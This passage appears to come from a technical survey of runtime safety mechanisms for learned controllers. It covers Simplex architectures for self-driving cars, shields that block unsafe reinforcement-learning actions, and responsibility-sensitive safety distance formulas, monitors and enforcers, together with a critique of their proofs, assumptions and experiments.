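The learned driver (the primary controller) keeps control until the rule layer finds an obstacle that the learned detector has missed and that the car could hit before it can stop. The rule layer then brakes until the learned detector reports the obstacle, and releases the brakes at that point even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. Hitting the deer may be better than hitting another vehicle, but the rule layer cannot compare the two, so it leaves the choice to the learned driver.

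In 2,400 simulations, a car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 metres per second from 10 to 100 metres away. In some of them, the vehicle was deleted from the learned detector's output. Below the speed limit, these runs ended exactly as they did when the car braked from the start, but above it, more of them ended in collisions.

The rule layer in Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may brake unnecessarily for a vehicle parked safely beside the car's path. It can respond only by braking.

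### Asking the learned driver to replan

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) adds two links between the layers to avoid some of these stops. The replanning link lets the learned driver propose a second action before the rule layer overrides it. If the first action fails the rule layer's check, the rule layer converts its constraints, such as the position of the missed obstacle, into a form that the planner accepts and requests a new action. The car executes the new action if it passes the same check, and otherwise brakes.

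Their Theorem 1 states that this procedure never selects an action that violates the constraints. It rests on three assumptions:

- The check is sound. It may reject a safe action but never approves an unsafe one.
- There is a set of states in which the rule layer always has a safe action available, and that action keeps the car in the set. The car starts in this set.
- The rule layer is working within its stated conditions, so the other two assumptions hold at the current moment.

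The proof covers the three possible outcomes. The original and revised actions reach the motors only if they pass a sound check, and the braking action is safe by the second assumption.

The theorem covers only a single decision. To keep the car safe afterwards, the constraints must also require the next state to be recoverable, as the Simplex switching rule does. The theorem also leaves out replanning time. If replanning takes a tenth of a second, a car moving at 17.7 metres per second travels almost 1.8 metres before it finishes. Adding that tenth to the delay L in the earlier example lowers the safe speed to about 17 metres per second.

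Replanning also gives an imperfect check a second chance to approve an unsafe action, the problem with repeated proposals that Wan and colleagues describe.

### Which learned outputs the rule layer may use

In Synergistic Simplex, the rule layer uses the learned driver's lane detection to judge which obstacles matter. It brakes for an obstacle the learned driver missed in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything beyond the adjacent lanes. Safety engineers traditionally keep unverified outputs like lane detection out of the safety software, because an error could disable the protection.

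Bansal and colleagues model the car's software as a graph to determine which outputs are admissible. Each node is a function, such as lane detection or planning, and an arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first. A fault passes along each arrow with some probability. The graph has no loops, and all paths end at a single node, such as the planner. A function counts as independent of the learned obstacle detector if no path connects them in either direction. Lane detection qualifies because neither function uses the other's output.

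Three probabilities determine the risk, and the table uses invented values for them. A lane fault makes the final driving decision unsafe with probability f1 = 20%. A missed obstacle makes it unsafe with probability f2 = 90% if there is no rule layer. With the lane link, a lane fault misleads the rule layer with probability f3 = 50%.

| What is faulty | Learned driver alone | Perception Simplex | With the lane link |
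|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection only | f2 = 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Lane detection only | f1 = 20% | f1 = 20% | f1 = 20% |
| Both | f1 + f2 − f1f2 = 92% | f1 = 20% | f1 + f2f3 − f1f2f3 = 56% |

Theorem 2 concerns the first row. As long as lane detection works, adding the lane link preserves the guarantee against missed obstacles. Theorem 3 concerns the last row, where the risk with the lane link always lies between the other two. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, but its size depends on f3. The risk in the last row would be about 27% if f3 were 10%, and 92% if f3 were 100%, when the rule layer would give no protection in this case.

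Theorem 4 prohibits the rule layer from using the output of upstream functions, which feed the learned obstacle detector. Suppose a preprocessing step deletes a real obstacle from the sensor data, so the learned detector misses it. Perception Simplex still brakes because its rule layer does not use the preprocessed data. If the rule layer did use them, it could miss the obstacle too. With a 90% chance that a missed obstacle leads to an unsafe decision and a 50% chance that the preprocessing fault misleads the rule layer, the risk rises from zero to 45%. Bansal and colleagues also exclude downstream functions, such as a planner that relies on the detected obstacles, because linking them back to the rule layer could create a loop that their model does not cover.

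### Tests with missed obstacles

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in the CARLA driving simulator, with TransFuser++ as the learned driver. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger had trained TransFuser++ in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) to imitate a rule-based driver that had access to the simulator's true state. To simulate a missed detection, Bansal and colleagues recorded the learned driver's actions on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle present. They ran each configuration ten times, in clear daylight and without other traffic.

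| Configuration | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in a nearby lane: routes completed | Mean time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| With the lane link | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned driver crashed and the other two configurations stopped, so none completed the route. When the obstacle was in a nearby lane, no car hit it. With the lane link, the car released the throttle instead of making most of the emergency stops, which is why the completed routes still took about 15 seconds. This car braked when the detected lane boundary suggested that the obstacle protruded slightly into its lane.

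The improvement from one completed route to seven is large for ten runs, but it comes from one staged situation, with weather and a time of day that suit the sensors. The LiDAR also delivered only two scans a second, and the computing delay in the safe-speed formula does not include the wait for a new scan. If that wait can last half a second, the limit in the earlier example falls from 17.7 metres per second to about 14.4.

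TransFuser++ cannot accept external constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested the replanning link separately in nuPlan, a simulator for driving planners. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with a missed obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner started a lane change before the car entered the zone where the rule layer brakes. Bansal and colleagues give no result for the same planner without the link, so it is unclear how many of the 29 completed runs depended on the link.

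Nobody has tested the two links together. Bansal and colleagues argue that separate tests are valid because the mechanisms are structurally independent. But in a combined system, the lane link could affect replanning. If the rule layer wrongly placed an obstacle in the next lane, it might never signal the planner to avoid that obstacle.

### Lane and obstacle detection from one network

The guarantee assumes that all obstacles are stationary. It also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, so Bansal and colleagues consider it applicable to highways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. It does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road or a car cutting in. Bansal and colleagues also assume that no sensor fails and, in their experiments, that lane detection is correct.

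The last assumption is the most contentious because lane and obstacle detection in TransFuser++ are closely related. *TransFuser* (2022) describes its predecessor, which derives both the lane markings and the positions of other vehicles from one set of bird's-eye-view features. Jaeger and colleagues likewise trained a single encoder, or backbone, on both tasks. Sharing a backbone is common because it saves computation, as *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2024) explains. But if glare or an unfamiliar scene distorts the shared features, the network may misplace the lane and miss an obstacle at the same time.

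The definition of independence in Synergistic Simplex prohibits a path between the two functions but allows a common source that feeds both. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, makes a finer distinction. According to exida's *iso 26262 independence and related terms*, dependent failures include cascading failures, in which one component causes another to fail, and common-cause failures. Freedom from interference means only the absence of cascading failures. The definition in Synergistic Simplex is closer to freedom from interference than to full independence.

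Bansal and colleagues reply that neither design's guarantees cover lane errors. A car that misjudges its lane may drift into oncoming traffic however its rule layer handles obstacles. They compare correct lane detection to working brakes, which every Simplex design for cars assumes. The reply is right about the theorem, because Theorem 2 considers only cases in which lane detection works and so remains true even if the two functions share a backbone.

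A shared backbone affects how often the theorem applies. Suppose the network misses one obstacle in 1,000 and gets the lane wrong equally often. Independent errors would coincide once in a million cases, but if one missed obstacle in ten came with a lane error, the two would coincide once in 10,000.

The comparison with brakes is also weak, because Perception Simplex needs brakes to stop for an obstacle but does not need to know where the lanes are. Suppose the learned driver misses a truck parked ahead and also places the lane boundary too far to one side. Perception Simplex brakes, because its LiDAR detector sees the truck. If the rule layer relies on the learned lane boundary, it may place the truck in the next lane and only release the throttle. Bansal and colleagues say that lane faults add no new failure modes compared with Perception Simplex, but their Theorem 3 allows a higher risk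 for this combination of faults.

The experiments cannot show how often this would happen, because replaying actions from an empty road simulates a missed obstacle without disturbing the features the network uses to derive the lanes.

One remedy would be to detect lanes with a separate network and a different kind of sensor. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) cautions that different sensing principles can reduce but not eliminate shared performance weaknesses. Another remedy follows from Zheng and colleagues' proposal that learned components pass on their uncertainty and report when their assumptions no longer hold. The rule layer could then brake, as in Perception Simplex, whenever an obstacle's lane was uncertain. The vehicle would complete fewer routes, and the change would not help when the network assigned high confidence to the wrong lane.

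## Shields that block a learning agent's unsafe actions

Engineers usually finish training a controller before it controls a real machine. A reinforcement learning agent, however, learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it will sometimes try a dangerous action. A shield is a rule envelope that blocks such actions both during and after training. Unlike Simplex, it overrides individual actions and otherwise leaves the agent in control.

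### Solving a game in advance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) took an earlier technique for correcting software at run time and adapted it to learning agents. Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and has to learn which water levels save heating energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

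Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. G means "always" and X means "at the next step", which is one second later in this example. G(level < 100) rules out an overflow. The formula

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds.

The shield also needs an abstract model of the environment, which leaves out everything irrelevant to safety, such as the heater's energy use. For the tank, the model specifies only that up to 1 litre per second can flow out, and that between 1 and 2 litres per second can flow in when the valve is open. It does not include the probability of each flow.

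Software combines the requirements and the model into a game. The controller picks valve settings, the environment picks flows, and the controller loses if it ever breaks a requirement. To solve the game, the software starts with all states that break no requirement. It removes each state from which the environment can force the game out of this set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, the game's counterpart of a recoverable set. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the game in this region.

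The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield does not let the valve open above 93 litres because, once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in six litres, enough to bring the tank from 94 litres to 100. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose three litres in three seconds with the valve closed.

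Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent behind the shield never breaks a requirement and always has at least one action available. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. Neither proof depends on how the agent learns.

Both proofs depend on the model covering everything the environment can do. A leaking tank, for example, could lose water faster than the model permits. The game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. In the tank example, all such behaviour leads to a single state from which the controller always wins. In that state, a shield built from this game would block nothing and raise no alarm.

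### Restricting the choice or correcting it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe.

Pre-shielding requires a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, even with an already trained agent that has no information about the shield, but it complicates learning. Suppose the agent proposes opening the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed. The agent's software could penalise the proposal, but that may not stop the agent from making similar ones. It could instead credit the proposal with the reward earned by keeping the valve closed, but then the agent may keep proposing to open it. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training.

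Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank several actions, so that the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one. *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* (Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to simulated highway driving. In each cycle, the shield picks the highest-ranked action that keeps the time to collision with every other vehicle at two seconds or more. Tran and colleagues report that the shield prevented collisions with little loss of driving efficiency on roads with one and three lanes. To save time, the shield looks ahead only as far as the next check, so it does not establish, as solving a game in advance would, that a safe action will still exist afterwards.

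### Blocking actions above a risk threshold

On a slippery floor, almost any movement has some chance of ending badly. A shield that demands certainty would block most actions, so a probabilistic shield allows small risks. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe software that computes the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′).

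The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P is the probability of reaching each one, and r(s′) is the probability of a later violation if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The software stores the results in advance, and the shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a robot is crossing a wet platform and will be safe after its next move. Its risk threshold is 0.05, and according to the model, it slips on 20% of its moves. These numbers are invented.

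| Action | Chance of falling off after a slip | Risk in the model (20% slips) | Shield's decision | Real risk if the robot slips 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move away from the edge | 5% | 0.01 | Allow | 0.02 |
| Continue down the middle | 20% | 0.04 | Allow | 0.08 |
| Move along the edge | 100% | 0.20 | Block | 0.40 |

If the robot actually slips 40% of the time, the shield still allows it to continue down the middle at a risk of 0.08. The software works as designed and raises no alarm, but the threshold no longer limits the real risk.

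The threshold can also be relative. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a shield that blocks an action if its risk is more than a set multiple of the safest available action's risk. With a maximum ratio of two, the robot could only move away from the edge. A relative threshold adapts to situations where every action is dangerous, but if one action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any.

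Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations and computed risks only ten steps ahead, partly because errors in an estimated model accumulate over longer periods. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. It helped less against several ghosts, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep them from surrounding the player. With three ghosts the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four the agent won no games with or without the shield.

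### Where learning enters the shield

A shield's transition probabilities, such as how often the robot slips or how likely a ghost is to turn a given way, often come from data. So does the mapping from raw observations to the states of the abstract model. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user supplies this mapping as a function, which may just read off coordinates or may have to round continuous measurements. For a robot that locates itself with a camera, a learned perception model would have to do part of the mapping.

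An error in the mapping makes the shield look up the wrong state. If the robot is at the edge but the mapping places it one metre further in, the shield may apply a risk of 0.04 to a move whose real risk is 0.20. Even if the stored risks and the proof are correct, they don't apply to the robot's actual position.

Pranger and Könighofer's experiments exclude both kinds of error because their software generates the abstract model from the same definition as the simulated world. In one test, an agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept falls rare throughout training. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. These results show what a shield can do with a correct model, which a robot in a real building would not have.

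### Shields for a range of possible models

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimated probability with an interval. They design the shield for the worst value in every interval, so it is safe for any model whose probabilities lie within those intervals.

If the robot on the platform slipped 20 times in 100 trial moves, their method gives a 95% interval for its slip rate of about 13% to 29%. At 29%, the risk of continuing down the middle is 0.058, so the shield blocks that move. With 200 slips in 1,000 moves, the interval narrows to about 18% to 23%. The worst-case risk falls to 0.045, so the shield allows the move. More data thus makes the shield less restrictive. A real shield needs wider intervals than these, because all of its intervals have to be correct at the same time.

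Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their robust shield with one that uses single estimates, on two versions of each of three simulated tasks. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. With small and moderate samples, the shield based on single estimates often missed the required safety level, although its agents frequently earned high rewards. The robust shield met the requirement wherever the researchers could build it, but for some tasks the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could satisfy the requirement. With more data, rewards approached those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities.

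They measured safety over only 15 episodes at a time. Their standard Pac-Man task allows the agent to be caught in at most 5% of episodes. But an agent caught in 10% would still survive 15 episodes in a row about one time in five. The experiments can therefore expose a bad shield, but the evidence that a shield meets a strict limit comes mainly from the proof.

The proof holds with 95% confidence if several conditions are met. The abstract model must contain the right states, and the mapping to them must be correct. Engineers must also know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have, because no amount of data can show that an event never happens. Finally, the samples must come from the environment in which the agent will operate. If someone waxes the floor after the 1,000 trial moves, the interval calculated from those moves will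 be narrow but wrong.

Sampling every action in every state also requires a simulator, since some of those actions are dangerous. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probabilities while the agent learns and recomputes the shield as the intervals around the estimates shrink. Safety and learning then conflict. Suppose an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, so the agent may never collect the data that would show it to be acceptable. An optimistic shield uses the 10% and allows the action, which provides the data, but the true risk may exceed the limit. The method assumes that the possible transitions are known and that the environment does not change.

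### Small risks that add up

A threshold on each action's risk does not limit the total risk, even if the model is perfect. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small example. A machine takes three steps and must not fail more than 20% of the time. At each of the first two steps, it can choose between a harmless move and one with a 10% risk of failure. The third step always has a 10% risk.

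When a shield checks the risky move at the first step, it assumes the machine will act as safely as possible afterwards. It calculates a 19% risk of failure (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) and allows the move. At the second step it leaves out the risk already taken, gets 19% again and allows the second risky move. A machine that makes both moves fails 27.1% of the time.

The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this by keeping a budget, the probability of failure the agent is still allowed. The average budget after an action, counting a failure as 1, must not exceed the budget before it. The machine starts with a budget of 0.2. After the first risky move, its remaining budget y must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9y ≤ 0.2, so y is at most 0.111. The shield then blocks the second risky move, which would require a budget of 0.19, but allows the harmless move, which requires only 0.10. *Probabilistic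 Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already achieved a strict guarantee for known models by adding safety information to the agent's state.

Heck and colleagues also prove that a shield that sees only the agent's choices so far cannot both guarantee a risk limit between 0 and 1 and allow every agent that respects it. For example, a coin toss might send the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, under a limit of 50%. An agent that would choose the fatal action only in the left room respects the limit, but one that would choose it in both rooms exceeds it. Once the agent is in the left room, the shield cannot tell which of the two it is dealing with. A budget gives the shield this missing information because the agent must divide its permitted risk between the rooms before the coin toss.

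Heck and colleagues build up a shield from records of past behaviour, adding a permitted choice only if the total risk stays within a set limit. They tested it with a 20% limit on crashes, using a simulated delivery drone whose unshielded controller crashed 24% of the time. A shield that required certainty of safety prevented all crashes but allowed only 21% of the controller's choices. A shield with a threshold for each action allowed every choice and left the crash rate at 24%. The new shield allowed 66% of choices and kept the crash rate at 20%, but it requires full knowledge of the transition probabilities.

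### When no action is safe enough

In the water-tank design, the agent always has a safe action as long as the model is right. A probabilistic shield with a threshold for each action can't guarantee this, because bad luck can take the agent to a state where every action exceeds the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the actions in such a state have risks of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.60. Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield allows only the action with a risk of 0.30. Brorholt and colleagues allow every action within a set margin of the safest, so a margin of 0.05 would also allow the action with a risk of 0.35. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds a shield from a fixed dataset, assumes in its definitions that a safe action always exists, but in practice it uses a similar margin when none does.

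When no action is safe, choosing the least dangerous one is sensible, but it leaves the agent in control at six times the permitted risk. The rule does not raise an alarm or hand control to a fallback. Designers who want either must add it, and an empty list of safe actions would be a natural trigger.

The budget method prevents this situation if its model is right. The shield permits an action only if the remaining budget covers the safest continuation from every possible next state. If the initial budget is too small, engineers cannot build the shield, so they discover the problem before the machine starts.

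### Repairing a broken assumption at run time

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect when a shield's model is wrong. The specifications list assumptions about the environment separately from the guarantees that the system must meet, and a checker compares each observation with the assumptions. This works because a single observation can refute an assumption that two things never happen together, though it could not refute a probabilistic claim, such as that a robot slips 20% of the time.

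The first test, Minepump, concerns a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run after the water gets high and must stop after methane appears, because the pump could ignite the gas. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both requirements.

When the checker detects this, the system pauses the agent and starts a repair. A logic-based learning program first weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. A second program checks whether a controller can still meet all the guarantees. If not, the first program weakens the guarantees as well, and the second builds a new shield. In Minepump, the repaired rule requires pumping at high water only when there is no methane. Engineers can read the new rule and see what changed.

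The researchers trained agents while the original assumption held, then tested them in a mine where it failed. Success means meeting the repaired requirements, and rewards closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Success in training | Success after the assumption failed | Mean reward after it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
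| Learning agent without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent with a self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

The fixed shield in the table let the agent's action through whenever the requirements conflicted. The self-repairing shield succeeded at almost the same reward, but its 100% is measured against the weakened requirements. When high water and methane coincide, the pump stays off and the mine may flood. To guarantee that the water eventually recedes, Georgescu and colleagues also had to assume that methane-free periods of at least two time steps keep recurring.

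Their second test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The original specification assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per time step under water. In the test, oxygen fell twice as fast once it reached a certain level. The repair corrected the oxygen rule, kept the requirement never to run out, and dropped only the obligations to reach divers who were now too deep.

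The agent with a fixed shield ran out of oxygen and scored 0. The agent with the self-repairing shield never ran out and scored 59 on average, compared with 76 for an agent whose designers gave it the correct oxygen rule from the start. These averages come from five training runs with widely varying scores, so the difference between 59 and 76 may be due to chance. Agents trained with two methods that teach them to respect constraints without a shield also avoided running out, but scored only 20 and 22. In Minepump, agents trained with the same two methods met the requirements during training but almost never after the assumption failed.

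The checker can detect only violations of assumptions that someone has written down, and only through the mapping from observations to logical statements. It would miss a methane sensor that fails and reads zero. Georgescu and colleagues also note that the repair can be slow when specifications are large or violations are frequent. A drone in flight, unlike a video game, can't wait for a new shield, so it would need a separate fallback until the repair is finished.

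## Responsibility-sensitive safety as a formula for driving distance

No rule for cars can prevent every collision, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore aim only to guarantee that a car following their rules never causes a collision. They developed the model, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), at Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to car makers.

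Responsibility-sensitive safety relies on a rule because test driving cannot provide enough evidence of safety. Its developers estimated that human driving causes about one death per million hours, and that society will expect self-driving cars to have a death rate a thousand times lower. Demonstrating this on the road would take about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

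### The formula term by term

Suppose one car follows another in the same lane. RSS defines the distance between them as safe if the rear car can avoid a collision even when the front car suddenly brakes hard and the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds. The minimum safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at a or less during that time and then brakes at b or more. B is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car.

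The first three terms are the same as in the Simplex calculation for a vehicle approaching a wall. The fourth subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops.

In this example, one car follows another, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car travels 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 metres per second. It needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops within 25 metres, so the safe distance is 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving.

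People choose four of the numbers in this calculation, and the result is sensitive to them. Each row below changes one value.

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 56.5 m |
| Rear car accelerates at 5.5 m/s² instead of 2 | 50.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 58.8 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m |
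| Front car is stationary | 65.4 m |

The derivation also assumes that the front car may brake harder than the rear car. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop in less space. But the front car starts slowing first, so the gap shrinks by about 1.9 metres before the rear car's stronger braking takes effect. *Safe and Protected* (Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2026) notes that other researchers have since derived separate formulas for the two cases.

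### Dangerous situations and proper responses

RSS has a similar formula for the sideways distance between cars. It assumes that both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then stop drifting, and it requires a small margin between them at the end. A situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthways and sideways. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are therefore not in danger if the sideways gap is large enough.

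When a situation becomes dangerous, each car must make what RSS calls a proper response, which depends on whether the gap ahead or the sideways gap was still safe just before. If the cars were in the same lane and the gap ahead became too short, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b after its response time, and the front car must not brake harder than B. If the sideways gap became too short, both cars must stop moving towards each other. A car must also brake when someone cuts in too closely, even though the other driver made the mistake. If a car with a green light has room to brake for one stuck in the junction, it must do so.

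These definitions determine responsibility for a collision. An investigator finds the last moment before the situation became dangerous, and any car that failed to make the proper response after that moment is responsible, so both cars can be. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues originally called that moment the "blame time", but later versions of the paper use a more neutral term. They intend the definitions of responsibility to formalise common sense, not the law. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies the definitions to 37 types of situation that precede about 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes in the United States. The purpose is to show that people would judge responsibility in the same way, not that the car would avoid those crashes.

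The difference matters most for a child hidden behind a parked car. Suppose the child might run into the road at 10 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car passing five metres to the side of the parked cars would have to drive at less than 1 metre per second to be sure of stopping in time. They consider this too defensive, so they define responsibility differently for this case. The car is not responsible if it does not accelerate once the child is visible, brakes at b or more after its response time, and has a lower average speed than the child between that first sighting and the collision. At a sideways distance x, a car can meet these conditions at any constant speed below

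v = b(√(ρ² + 2x/b) − ρ).

With the response time and braking from the earlier example, this allows 4.6 metres per second at a distance of five metres. The car could still hit the child at that speed, but under the definition it would not be to blame.

### The proof and its conditions

The proof that a compliant car never causes a collision uses induction, like the argument for the Simplex switching rule. The car starts either stationary or in a situation that is not dangerous. If the next moment is not dangerous either, no collision can happen. If it is dangerous, the car makes the proper response, and the safe distance is long enough for that response to work, so a collision can happen only if the other road user breaks the rules. With several cars nearby, the software checks each one separately, without needing to predict minutes of traffic, and obeys all the resulting limits together.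 It can always do so by braking and ending any sideways movement.

The car must respond within ρ and keep to its own limits on speed, acceleration and braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave hidden road users and roads without lanes out of the written proof, and describe extending it to these cases as tedious but straightforward.

The guarantee also depends on what other drivers do. If the front car in the earlier example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a car following at 40.4 metres hits it at about 6.3 metres per second. Under RSS, the front driver is responsible for the collision because they exceeded the braking limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that B describes reasonable behaviour, not necessarily what a car can physically do. A low value of B lets cars drive closer together, but it also shifts responsibility for the resulting collisions to drivers who brake hard. There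 would be no collisions if all road users kept to the rules, but self-driving cars will share the road with people who do not.

### Sensing errors and undetected vehicles

The proof takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat errors in these measurements separately. The sensing system can mistake a dangerous situation for a safe one, which they call a safety-critical miss, or a safe situation for a dangerous one, which they call a safety-critical ghost. A ghost may cause the car to brake hard at high speed with another car close behind.

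Their remedy is to build three sensing subsystems on different technologies and accept the verdict of any two. Suppose each subsystem has a probability of at most p of a miss, and the same for a ghost. Suppose also that two subsystems make the same kind of error together at most c times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The probability that the combined system makes either kind of error is then at most

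6cp².

If the errors are independent (c = 1), each subsystem can make each kind of error at most once in about 77,000 hours to keep the combined rate at one error per billion hours. Engineers could test that with around 100,000 hours of recordings instead of a billion. But if c is 100, the limit becomes once in about 775,000 hours.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from the physics of the sensors that c should be small. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and LiDAR, but the researchers expect it to cause different errors, with cameras missing objects and LiDAR reporting nonexistent ones. They do not measure how often the subsystems fail together.

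Majority voting suppresses ghost detections, but it also ignores some true ones. If only one subsystem detected a stationary truck, the other two would outvote it, whereas Perception Simplex would brake.

If the system as a whole misses the vehicle ahead, the formula has no distance or speed to use. Hoffmann and colleagues write the check as a requirement that every detected object be far enough away. If no objects are detected, the requirement is automatically met, so the check allows the car to accelerate and raises no alarm. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second first detects a stationary truck 50 metres ahead, when the formula requires 65.4 metres. If the car responds no faster than the formula assumes, it hits the truck at about 11 metres per second, even though it obeys the rules from the moment of detection.

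### From requirements to monitors

RSS specifies conditions that a car's movements must satisfy, but not how to control the car. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) translates two of its rules, on distances ahead and to the side, into temporal logic so that software can check them on recordings. For each moment, the monitor computes whether the cars have broken a rule and how far they are from breaking it.

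The translation uncovered gaps in the definitions. The original rules did not cover two cars that are already too close in both directions when a recording begins. They also gave no separate response for when both distances become unsafe at the same instant. This simultaneous change practically never happens in continuous time, but a recording has only ten samples a second, and the researchers found many such cases. The researchers added a rule for each situation.

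They then applied the monitor to highway traffic and found that human drivers did not often break the rules. This result depends on the parameters, which included a response time of only 0.5 seconds. With that response time and their other values (acceleration of 5.5 m/s², and braking of 4 and 10 m/s²), the formula requires 55.4 metres between two cars at 20 metres per second, 15 metres more than in the earlier example.

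Engineers can also derive a monitor from a proof. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, can verify the RSS distance for two cars in one lane. A related tool, ModelPlex, turns the verified model into a test on successive measurements. The test fails if the rear car accelerates when it should brake, or if the front car brakes harder than B. In the second case, the rear car may have done nothing wrong, but the proof no longer applies. This alarm could trigger a fallback, but it may come too late because the front car is already braking too hard when it sounds.

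### An enforcer tested on agents trained to crash

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues built an enforcer that replaces a driving agent's action when the RSS distance requires it. They wrote its rules in Asmeta, a set of tools for specifying and checking software. The enforcer treats the agent as a black box, so it works like a post-shield.

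They tested two kinds of neural-network agent in a highway simulator. Training penalised the base agent for collisions and rewarded the adversarial agent for them. The simplest enforcer slows the car when the gap is shorter than the RSS distance. A more cautious version always uses the distance for a car at top speed behind a stationary one. A third version uses the normal RSS distance and also speeds the car up when the gap is much larger than necessary. The table gives results for a single lane with one decision per second and 50 runs per configuration. The base agent never crashed in these runs.

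| Enforcer | Base agent: mean distance | Adversarial agent: crashes | Adversarial agent: mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 km | 50 of 50 | 0.08 km |
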